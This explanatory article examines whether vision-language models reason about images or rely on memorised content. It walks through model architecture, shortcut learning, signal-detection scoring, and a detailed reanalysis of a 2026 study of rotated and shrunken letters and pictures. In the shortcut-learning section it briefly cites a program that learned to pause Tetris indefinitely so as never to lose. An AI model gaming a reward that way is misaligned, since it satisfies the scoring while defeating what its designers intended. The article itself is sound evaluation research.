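# Do vision-language models reason or memorise? The evidence from rotation, scaling and finetuning

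## What would show that a model reasons about an image instead of relying on memory?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A single model can usually answer questions about a photograph, transcribe a scanned page, read a value off a chart, and judge whether two pictures show the same object. VLMs do well on many benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, but good scores don't show how the models reach their answers. A model may answer correctly by working with the shapes and positions in the image, or by drawing on similar pictures in its training data and the words that went with them.

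Researchers have tried to distinguish reasoning from memory in two main ways. Some rotate or resize an image and check whether the model still answers correctly. Others train the model further on one visual task and check whether it improves on another. How to interpret either result depends on how a vision-language model turns an image into text.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs share the layout described in *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models faster. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a small connecting network adapts them for a language decoder, which is a large language model like those behind text chatbots. The decoder takes the adapted vectors and the question as input and generates the answer.

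*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for how Alibaba's models process an image of 224 × 224 pixels, such as a picture of the letter R. The vision encoder divides the picture into 16 rows of 16 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and computes a starting vector for each patch from its own pixels. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that combine information across patches, so the vector for the leg of the R also comes to include information about the bowl above it. The connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one, reducing the 256 vectors to 64 visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a square of 28 × 28 pixels but, as *ConvCue* (2026) points out, may also carry context from elsewhere in the image. A marker is added at each end, so the language decoder receives 66 tokens.

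Patch and token sizes vary from model to model. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches, and each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. For an image of 896 × 896 pixels, *VTCBench* (2025) counts 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports that the tokens arrive row by row in both models, like text on a page.

The decoder writes its answer one token at a time. If V stands for the visual tokens, Q for the tokens of the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer Y is the product

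p(Y | V, Q) = p(y₁ | V, Q) × p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

This formula allows V to have little effect on the output. A decoder trained on enough text can answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, with hardly any help from the picture. Training doesn't prevent this either. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images but scored it only on the text, which favoured keeping visual information that helped to predict words. An object's exact angles and curves probably help with that less often than its name.

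Rotation and resizing cause problems at the start of this process. Turning the R by 90° moves every stroke into a different patch, with different pixels inside it. Shrinking it to a tenth of its width, on a canvas of the same size, leaves the whole letter about 22 pixels across, smaller than the square of pixels that a single token represents. A person still sees the same letter, but the encoder receives quite different numbers. The usual encoder design has no built-in way to cancel such changes, as Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, so a model has to learn to do it.

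### Invariance and equivariance

There are two things a model could learn here. Write I for the image, t for a transformation such as a quarter turn, t(I) for the transformed image, and f for what the model computes. The model is *invariant* to t if

f(t(I)) = f(I).

An invariant model names the upright R and the turned R alike as "R". The model is *equivariant* if

f(t(I)) = T(f(I)),

where T is a change in the model's output or internal vectors that corresponds to t. Suppose f yields a letter and an angle. The upright image gives (R, 0°) and the turned one gives (R, 90°), so T adds 90° to the angle and leaves the letter alone. Qiu and colleagues use the word in this practical sense: the model recognises that the content is the same and can also tell what happened to it. (In strict mathematics invariance is the special case in which T changes nothing.)

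Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on the question. Naming an animal calls for invariance, while saying which way an arrow points calls for equivariance. Reading also calls for equivariance, because an N turned on its side is a Z. A model that answers "R" to every image is perfectly invariant, so a test of invariance has to include images with different correct answers.

### Reasoning, memorising and shortcuts

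The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes memorisation as replaying patterns learned from the training data, and reasoning as applying general rules to a new case step by step. Experimenters can't observe either one directly in a VLM, so they need testable definitions. Here, a model *reasons* about an image if it gets the answer from what the image shows, using a procedure that works for any content of the relevant kind. It *memorises* if the answer depends on how closely the content resembles training material. Researchers also use "memorisation" in other senses, such as the effect of deleting one training example on a model's predictions (*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2025).

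The definition of reasoning does not require a model to work the way a person does. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a giant lookup table of memorised sums with a network that has learned a general method of addition. The network is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas the lookup table is not, because it fails on new sums.

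These definitions imply that a general procedure should work equally well on familiar and unfamiliar content, while memory should fail as content becomes less familiar. Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested this with text in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, they asked language models to add two-digit numbers in base 10, which is very common in training data, and in bases such as 9 and 11, which are rare. Across 11 tasks, the models mostly beat chance on the unusual version but did consistently worse on it than on the usual one. We would expect this if the models combined some general skill with some reliance on the familiar case. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) reports that memorisation and reasoning can even grow together, since models trained on logic puzzles got better at reasoning as they memorised many of the puzzles.

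Qiu and colleagues apply the prediction to images, using letters from well-known and little-known scripts. The prediction holds only if the two versions of the task are equally hard, a condition that Wu and colleagues state for their own tasks. Even for a reader who knows neither alphabet, a letter full of small loops may be harder to compare with its rotated copy than an L is.

A model that doesn't rely on memory may still not have learned the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes another possibility, a *shortcut*, which is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.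 The network does very well on new pictures arranged the same way, so it is not relying on stored training pictures. But it falls to random guessing when the positions no longer match the shapes, because it has learned where the shapes are instead of what they look like. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data in a stated way, exposes such a rule.

| What the network learned | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | New pictures, positions changed |
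|---|---|---|---|
| The individual pictures, by rote | right | wrong | wrong |
| Position (shortcut) | right | right | wrong |
| Shape (intended rule) | right | right | right |

Some shortcuts also work on unfamiliar content, which complicates the prediction about familiarity. For example, a model could decide whether one letter is a rotated copy of another by comparing the amount of ink in each. Rotation does not change the amount of ink, so this method works in any alphabet except when two different letters use the same amount. Equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar scripts would therefore be evidence against memory, but it would not establish that the model compares shapes.

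Shortcuts that work without the image are easy to catch by removing it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes running three VLMs on 13 spatial tasks with every image removed. Many of the scores that held up without images came from models repeating one answer that was common in the answer key.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite habit of treating every failure as proof that the ability is missing. Neither rule can settle a case without a further control, and the experiments on transformed images need several.

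### What a transformed image can reveal

Psychologists developed a careful version of the rotation test long before VLMs existed. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other and was usually rotated as well. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

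The participants were wrong only 3.2% of the time. Their response times for matching pairs rose linearly with the angle of rotation, from about one second at 0° to four to six seconds at 180°. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60° per second. Matching objects rotated in depth took no longer than matching drawings rotated on the page. The participants said they had imagined one object rotating until it lined up with the other, though Shepard and Metzler treated this report with caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the later argument over whether the result shows that mental images are spatial.

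The design guards against easier strategies. The shapes were unfamiliar and meaningless, so names were of little use, and the "different" pairs were mirror images, so people couldn't simply look for a part that only one object had. A test whose "different" pairs show unrelated objects allows that second strategy. Response times also rose with the angle of rotation, which gives evidence about the process that accuracy alone could not. VLM experiments rarely have an equivalent measure. A model that replies with a single word does the same amount of computation at 20° as at 160°, so researchers mostly compare accuracy across angles and kinds of image.

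If a VLM matches rotated Latin letters but fails on rotated letters from a rare script, it may be relying on memory, or it may perceive the rare letters poorly. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using classic visual illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the rings around them. The researchers altered the pictures so that the textbook answer became false, and made control versions of both the original and altered pictures without the misleading surroundings. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. On the controls, its score fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, so some of its errors were perceptual, because the controls contained no illusion to remember. The fall was about twice as large when the illusion was present, as would happen if the model were recalling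 the textbook answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, had a smaller fall on the illusions than on the controls, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weak visual processing.

A model can also fail a task because it misunderstood the prompt, even if it has the ability being tested. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking an easier question under the same instructions, such as which number comes next in base 9. A model that answers correctly has at least understood the rule.

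Models sometimes work out the rule behind an image but fail to produce the right answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles in which one coloured grid turns into another, and asked for both the rule and the resulting grid. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort and without tools, got 77.1% of the grids right when the puzzles came as text and 5.6% when they came as images. Yet a substantial share of the rules that the models wrote for the image versions were the intended ones, so grid accuracy understated what the models had grasped from the images. With text, accuracy sometimes overstated their understanding, because a model could reach the right grid through an accidental pattern, for instance in the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours. The difficulty of producing an answer may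 also distort comparisons between models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that such demands hinder less capable models more, much as they hinder younger children more.

The remaining suspect is response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the image shows, and there the remedy is to score matching and different pairs separately. Call a pair positive if the images match and negative if they do not. TP and FN are the numbers of positive pairs that the model calls matching and different; TN and FP are the numbers of negative pairs that it calls different and matching. Then

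- true positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- true negative rate: TNR = TN / (TN + FP)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 matching and 100 different pairs.

| Model | TP | FN | TN | FP | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "No" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
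| Compares fairly well | 70 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The model that always answers "No" is right about every different pair and wrong about every matching one, so it scores 50% without using the images. The random guesser has the same accuracy, and only the two rates distinguish them. If the test had 20 matching and 180 different pairs, always answering "No" would score 90%. Qiu and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they asked several real models about rotated letters.

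A model that always answers "No" may still perceive the difference between matching and different pairs. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for different ones, it will answer "No" every time, but the probabilities still distinguish the pairs. Another check is to ask opposite questions ("same?" and "different?"). Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same reply to both in 46.82% of cases, so its answers to either question are poor evidence about what it perceived.

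Success on an unfamiliar script needs to be interpreted as carefully as failure, because experimenters can only guess what is unfamiliar to a model someone else trained. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training data that included about 30 million synthetic samples for reading text in 29 languages that the previous model didn't cover, as well as material on spatial reasoning. It also reports that well-known animals, landmarks and products appeared more often than obscure ones. A model trained this widely may have seen a script that an experimenter considers rare, or even rotated copies of it. Good results on that script would then be as consistent with broad training as with a general procedure.

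### What further training can reveal

The other test changes the model by *finetuning* it, which means training it further on a chosen task or dataset. A VLM's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by its original training. Researchers repeatedly run the model on new examples, measure how far its outputs are from what they want, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the gap. If the model also improves on a task or style of image that the new examples did not include, the training has *transferred*.

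Adjusting every weight is expensive, and it can damage what the model already knew. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions. For a weight matrix W and an input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to

Wx + s · L₁L₂x,

where s is a scaling factor. If W has d rows and k columns, L₁ is d × r and L₂ is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries; with r = 16, the two added matrices have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, used r = 16 and placed the additions in both the vision encoder and the language decoder. They also stored the original weights at reduced precision to save memory, a variant called QLoRA.

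*Supervised finetuning* (SFT) trains a model on examples with given answers. The usual penalty for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Yes", the penalty is about 1.6 when the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 when the model gave it 0.9. Training lowers the penalty, and any rule that makes "Yes" likely when it is correct, including a shortcut, will lower it.

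In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers, often with written reasoning before them, and a program or another model scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model can settle on its own steps instead of imitating a given solution. But a reward for correct final answers does not distinguish good reasoning from a lucky trick. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Many VLMs have already been trained with both SFT and RL before outside researchers work with them. For example, the makers of Qwen3-VL applied SFT on long worked solutions, then trained the model on the outputs of stronger models, then applied RL.

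The transfer test asks how far an improvement reaches. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, who trained models to judge whether towers of blocks would fall, arranged their tests by distance from the training examples:

- new towers of the same heights;
- taller or shorter towers;
- photographs of real towers in place of computer-generated ones;
- a related question about cause, namely whether other blocks would fall if one were removed.

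A model that had only memorised the training pictures would fail at the first step. If it relied on a shortcut tied to how the generated images look, it could pass that step but fail on the photographs. A general understanding of what holds a stack up should help with all four steps, although the question about cause also requires the model to work out what would happen to the stack with a block missing.

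A failure to transfer shows that this particular training taught something narrow. It is weaker evidence about the model before finetuning, which may have had general abilities that the new examples didn't require. The examples may also have been too uniform, or a few thousand may have been too few. If scores on both tasks rise, the model may still have learned nothing about blocks. It may already have been able to judge both tasks and lacked only the habit of answering such questions with a plain "Yes" or "No", which finetuning on either task would supply. To test for this, researchers can finetune a second copy on an unrelated yes-or-no task and see whether its scores on the block questions rise as much.

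## Can models tell that one image is a rotated or resized copy of another?

In April 2026, Qiu and colleagues at Boston University published a direct test of this question. They showed VLMs pairs of images and asked whether the second was a rotated, shrunken or identical copy of the first. A model that compares shapes should do about as well on an obscure script as on English letters. Most of the models did much better on some kinds of image than on others, and the researchers concluded that VLMs rely on familiar, nameable content and lack a firm grasp of geometry. Some of the results in their tables support this conclusion, but others contradict it.

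### The images, the pairs and the prompts

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *SERGE (SEmantic Richness & Geometric Evaluation)*, released the images they had started from. The collection has four parts, which differ in *semantic richness*, or how much familiar, nameable content an image has:

- Omniglot: 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, one example of each. The scripts range from Latin, Greek and Korean to Glagolitic, a medieval Slavic alphabet, and Tengwar, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented for his elves.
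- Times New Roman: the 52 capital and small letters of the English alphabet in print.
- Handwritten English: the same 52 letters, one handwritten example of each.
- PACS: 800 pictures of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people, with 200 each in the form of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

Each test pair consists of an unaltered image I followed by a transformed copy of either I (a positive pair) or another image J (a negative pair). Both kinds of pair include a transformed image, so a model can't pass by noticing that one picture looks tilted. The researchers rotated each of the 52 printed letters by 10° to 90° in steps of 10°, which gives 468 positive pairs. They left out negative pairs such as "a" and "A", whose right answer would be unclear.

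In the main test, the researchers rotated PACS pictures by 90°, 180° and 270°. Any other angle leaves empty corners, which they filled with white. White corners blend into the background of a black letter on white paper, but they stand out around a photograph.

The rotation prompt was "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?", followed by an instruction to answer Yes or No. Qiu and colleagues gave this prompt to six models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, and four of Alibaba's Qwen models. The number at the end of a Qwen model's name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights.

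### Rotated letters and pictures

Each cell below gives the true positive rate (TPR), then the true negative rate (TNR), then the accuracy in brackets, all in per cent.

| Model | Times New Roman | Handwritten English | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.1 / 100 (51.1) | 3.6 / 98.1 (50.9) | 2.0 / 99.5 (50.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.3 / 100 (52.7) | 26.9 / 98.1 (62.5) | 13.6 / 94.7 (54.2) |
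| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2 / 100 (50.1) | 0.0 / 100 (50.0) | 2.1 / 100.0 (51.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.6 / 100 (65.8) | 12.0 / 100 (56.0) | 13.5 / 99.8 (56.6) |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4 / 95.1 (74.3) | 39.1 / 96.6 (67.8) | 70.2 / 80.9 (75.6) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.6 / 100 (89.3) | 37.0 / 99.6 (68.3) | 55.1 / 98.7 (76.9) |

The models almost never mistook one letter for a rotated copy of another, except for GPT-5.2 on Omniglot. Nearly all their errors were missed matches. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised one of the 468 rotated printed letters and none of the handwritten ones.

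People find the task easy. Nine participants judged 60 pairs from printed English, handwritten English, Greek, Armenian and Malayalam, and made no mistakes. They took 2.28 seconds on average for printed English and 2.91 seconds for Malayalam, so an unfamiliar script slowed them only a little.

Larger models in the same family usually did better. On handwritten English, accuracy rose from 50.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 62.5% for the 32B model. But the 72B model scored 57.2% in an additional run, and its TPR on printed letters was only 4.8%. Later runs with the 32B model showed that changing the prompt could improve results more than increasing model size did.

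The PACS results look very different. TNR was at least 99.7% for every model on every kind of picture, so the table gives only the TPR.

| Model | Photograph | Painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2 | 10.2 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 84.8 |
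| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.3 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 73.2 |

GPT-5.2 nearly solved this version of the task. Four of the six models did worst on sketches, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to sketches' lack of semantic cues. Of the other two, which are the smallest models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worst on paintings, and Qwen3-VL-8B detected so few matches in any image type that the differences between types mean little.

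Qiu and colleagues also compare GPT-5.2's 84.8% on sketches with its 70.2% on Omniglot characters, which they treat as less semantically rich. But the sketches were rotated by 90°, 180° or 270° and the characters by 10° to 90°, so the gap could come from the content, the angles or both.

### How much of the failure is a habit of answering "No"?

A model that nearly always answers "No" may still detect a match, so Qiu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-32B with two other prompts. The first, which asked whether the two images were rotated versions of each other, changed accuracy by less than two points. The second required the model to choose between (A) both images show the same character, with one rotated, and (B) they show different characters.

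| Images | Prompt | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | Original | 5.98 | 99.15 | 52.56 |
| Times New Roman | Forced choice | 80.98 | 100.00 | 90.49 |
| Handwritten English | Original | 32.05 | 90.38 | 61.22 |
| Handwritten English | Forced choice | 99.36 | 53.85 | 76.60 |
| Omniglot | Original | 13.47 | 94.93 | 52.00 |
| Omniglot | Forced choice | 88.80 | 39.11 | 65.30 |

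On Omniglot the forced choice turned a model that nearly always said "different" into one that usually said "same". To find out whether it also got better at telling the pairs apart, we can borrow a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for this kind of problem. Suppose that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for a match. The amounts for different pairs form one bell curve, and the amounts for matching pairs form another of the same width, further to the right. The model answers "Yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Its *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

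d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A model with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of pair apart at all. Moving the threshold changes the TPR and the TNR but leaves d′ as it was.

For Omniglot the numbers are:

- original prompt: d′ = z(0.1347) − z(0.0507) = −1.104 − (−1.638) ≈ 0.53
- forced choice: d′ = z(0.8880) − z(0.6089) = 1.216 − 0.276 ≈ 0.94

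With the original prompt, the threshold was 1.37 standard deviations to the right of the midpoint between the curves, so the model rarely answered "Yes". With the forced choice, it was 0.75 standard deviations to the left. The new prompt mostly moved the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues describe as the model trading one kind of error for the other. Sensitivity also rose, from a d′ of 0.53 to 0.94, but remained low. Even with the threshold at the midpoint, the model would be right only about 61% of the time at the lower value and 68% at the higher.

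On printed letters, by contrast, accuracy rose from 52.56% to 90.49% without a single false match, so the original score had greatly understated what the model could do. But the forced choice may have made the task easier as well as removing the bias. Statement (A) refers to "the same character", so a model can choose it correctly by reading both letters as R, without working out whether rotating one image would produce the other.

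Changing the prompt hardly affected Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy. On Omniglot it scored 76.9% with the original prompt, 75.5% with the reworded one and 73.3% with the forced choice, and its scores on the English letters changed by less than three points. Qiu and colleagues infer that Gemini has no response bias and that its failures are geometric. The first inference is too strong, because Gemini rejected about 99% of the different Omniglot pairs and around half of the matching ones under all three prompts. It may have a strict threshold for calling two images a match, which these changes of wording don't affect.

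A tendency to answer "Yes" can cause the same problem. InternVL3.5-8B, one of two further models in the paper's appendix, accepted 88% to 100% of matching pairs of letters but rejected only 16% of the different pairs in print and 41% in Omniglot.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to teach the task in the prompt. In the few-shot version, they put two worked examples before the question. One paired a character from a script called Angelic with its rotated copy and was labelled a match. The other paired an Angelic character with a rotated Gujarati one and was labelled a non-match. In the *rotational grid* version, they showed the model one character at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in a single labelled picture, then a second grid for another character. They tested both versions on six Omniglot scripts with 194 characters in total.

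They report that both methods raised the TPR but often lowered the TNR, and they describe the larger models as "over-eager". Averaging the two rates shows whether a model gained more than it lost:

| Model | No examples | Few-shot | Rotational grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54 | 63 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 74 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 82 | 77 |
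| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70 | 62 | 72 |

*Average of TPR and TNR over Malayalam, Grantha, Tengwar, Balinese, Braille and Anglo-Saxon runes, in per cent, calculated from the paper's results for each script.*

"Over-eager" describes some of these results well, but not GPT-5.2's. With the grid, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted every matching Balinese pair but also 96% of the different ones, so it had just swapped one fixed answer for another. On Anglo-Saxon runes, two examples from other scripts raised GPT-5.2's TPR from 27.6% to 86.2% and its TNR from 96.6% to 100%. GPT-5.2 could evidently match rotated runes when the task was clearer, though its results with the original prompt alone suggested that it mostly couldn't. Gemini did worse with the examples on all six scripts.

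The bias and the examples together make it hard to conclude from a low score in the first table that a model lacks geometric information. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, could recover the angle of rotation from the vision encoders.

### Identical and shrunken images

A model might fail on a rotated Glagolitic letter because it perceives even the unrotated letter poorly. The identity test checks for this by using the same image twice in each positive pair, with a prompt that asks whether the two are the same characters.

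All six models scored 100% on printed letters. On handwritten English, five of them made one error each, judging two different letters to be the same. It may have been the same pair of look-alikes each time, such as a capital I and a small l. Five models scored between 96.7% and 99.7% on Omniglot. They could compare unfamiliar characters when neither image was rotated or resized, so poor perception of rare scripts is unlikely to account for most of their missed rotations.

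Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the exception, rejecting 37% of the identical Omniglot pairs. Qiu and colleagues take this as confirmation that its success depends on having memorised particular scripts. A result in their appendix fits poorly with that reading, because on PACS the same model was worse at recognising identical photographs than identical sketches. If familiar, nameable content helped it, the photographs should have been easier.

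In the scale test, the researchers shrank the second image to 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 of its original size and filled the space around it with white. They told the models to ignore differences in size and resolution.

| Model | Times New Roman | Handwritten English | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 / 97.6 (98.8) | 98.0 / 95.6 (96.8) | 61.8 / 93.0 (77.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 / 99.5 (99.8) | 98.4 / 92.3 (95.4) | 80.6 / 67.9 (74.2) |
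| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 / 100 (100) | 100 / 95.2 (97.6) | 55.0 / 97.1 (76.1) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100 / 97.6 (98.8) | 96.2 / 99.0 (97.6) | 58.6 / 95.4 (77.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.6 / 99.0 (98.8) | 98.1 / 98.1 (98.1) | 66.2 / 93.2 (79.7) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.0 / 100 (99.5) | 95.2 / 98.1 (96.6) | 75.0 / 90.1 (82.6) |

*TPR / TNR, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over the four sizes.*

The paper's clearest evidence that performance depends on familiarity is that every model scored above 95% on both sets of English letters and below 83% on Omniglot. Within Omniglot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 70.8% of the shrunken Greek letters as copies of the originals, and 3.9% of the Braille ones.

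Image size offers a less interesting explanation. Omniglot images are 105 × 105 pixels in the copy distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. At a scale of 0.1, the image is about 10 pixels across, and the character is smaller still. A pen stroke three pixels wide would shrink to 0.3 pixels and fade to pale grey. The handwritten English letters come from images of 1,200 × 900 pixels, according to Baselight's description of the source collection, *Handwritten English Characters And Digits*. At the same scale, one of those images still has 120 × 90 pixels, about as many as a full-size Omniglot image.

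Neither the paper nor the dataset card gives the size of the images the models received. If Qiu and colleagues kept the original sizes, Qwen2.5-VL would have received about 16 visual tokens for an Omniglot image and about 1,400 for a handwritten English one, since each token covers 28 × 28 pixels. If they enlarged the Omniglot images before shrinking them, the gap would be smaller. Either way, Braille is a poor choice of unfamiliar script, because its letters consist of small dots, which are the first thing to vanish when an image shrinks.

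Lost detail could explain much of the gap in some models. A model that missed every matching character at 0.1 and recognised all of them at the other three sizes would have a TPR of 75%, the same as Gemini's on Omniglot. For lost detail to explain the TPRs of 55% to 66% for GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen3-VL models, they would also have to miss many characters at 0.3, where the image is about 31 pixels across. All four models accepted at least 99% of the identical pairs, so shrinking clearly made them miss matches.

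Size can't explain all the errors, though. Qiu and colleagues report results by size for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, and both did markedly worse on Omniglot than on English at every size, including 0.9 of the original. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 61.8% of the shrunken Omniglot characters as matches and 62.8% of the identical ones. Shrinking the characters therefore made little difference, and the model has some difficulty with them that is unrelated to size.

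Complicated shapes are another possible cause. Qiu and colleagues measured each script's *perimetric complexity*, P²/A, where P is the total length of a character's outline and A is the area of its ink. The measure correlated only weakly (r = −0.18) with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the scale test, accounting for about 3% of the variation between scripts. This is evidence against this explanation, but it covers only one model and one transformation. The measure also ignores how much the characters in a script resemble one another, which probably matters more when the task is to tell them apart.

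### Does familiarity explain the rotation scores?

Familiarity doesn't predict scores on rotation as it does on scale. GPT-5.2 scored 67.8% on handwritten English and 75.6% on Omniglot, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 68.3% and 76.9%. GPT-5.2 also recognised 70.2% of the rotated Omniglot characters but only 53.4% of the rotated letters printed in Times New Roman, which is probably as familiar as anything in a model's training data.

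Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between handwriting and Omniglot. For Gemini, Qiu and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 65.5% to 71.3% on handwritten English and 76.4% to 77.4% on Omniglot. The first interval is somewhat too narrow because it counts nine rotations of one letter as nine different letters. In the worst case, where all nine rotations of a letter succeed or fail together, the interval would be about 62% to 75%, which is still below Omniglot's.

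Response bias is a more serious worry. GPT-5.2 answered "Yes" more readily for Omniglot characters, wrongly accepting 19% of the different pairs, compared with 5% for printed characters. Calculating d′ from the published rates corrects for this bias if the bell-curve assumption is roughly right. The table adds Molmo2-8B, the other model from the appendix, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the forced choice.

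| Model | Times New Roman | Handwritten English | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | about 3.9 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.44 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, forced choice | about 3.9 | 2.59 | 0.94 |

*Sensitivity d′ on the rotation task. The two approximate values count half a false match where the model made none, because d′ would otherwise be infinite.*

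After the correction, GPT-5.2's results weakly support the familiarity explanation instead of contradicting it. Its sensitivity was highest on print and lowest on Omniglot, although the gap between handwriting and Omniglot is small enough to be noise. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's results strongly support the explanation once the forced choice removes the model's bias towards answering "No", but reading the letters helps with the prompt used.

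Gemini's results fit the explanation only in part. Gemini was far better at print than at anything else, but no better at handwritten English than at a mixture of 50 scripts. Molmo2-8B's results contradict the explanation. It recognised 5% of the rotated printed letters and 41% of the rotated Omniglot characters. Its TNRs were similar on both, so a difference in bias can't account for the gap.

The contrast between print and handwriting is a problem for one version of the familiarity explanation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models depend on *semantic anchors*, names or known concepts that they can match without comparing shapes. A handwritten R has the same name as a printed one, and the models clearly read both kinds of letter well enough to match each with a smaller copy. Yet Gemini's TPR on rotated letters fell from 78.6% in print to 37.0% in handwriting. Messy writing can't have caused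 mismatches between the two images, since the second was an exact rotated copy of the first. Having a name for the letter therefore doesn't by itself explain why Gemini did better with print.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models use object recognition as a shortcut instead of reasoning about the transformation. They gave the models the rotated PACS pairs again, but with questions about the object. When asked to pick the main object from a list of seven, the models scored between 94.5% and 100%, where guessing would score about 14%. When asked whether the object was, for example, a dog, they scored between 86.3% and 99.8%. On the rotation question, with the same pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% on photographs and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 77.7%.

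The comparison shows that a model can name a rotated giraffe without noticing that it has seen the same picture twice, but it isn't evidence that the models used names to answer the rotation question. A model that did so would see two giraffes and answer "Yes", so its TPR would be close to 100%. The Qwen models can't have been doing this, because they answered "No" on most matching pairs. GPT-5.2 showed hardly any gap. It scored 99.5% on the rotation question for photographs and paintings, at least as high as its score on the question about whether the object was a dog.

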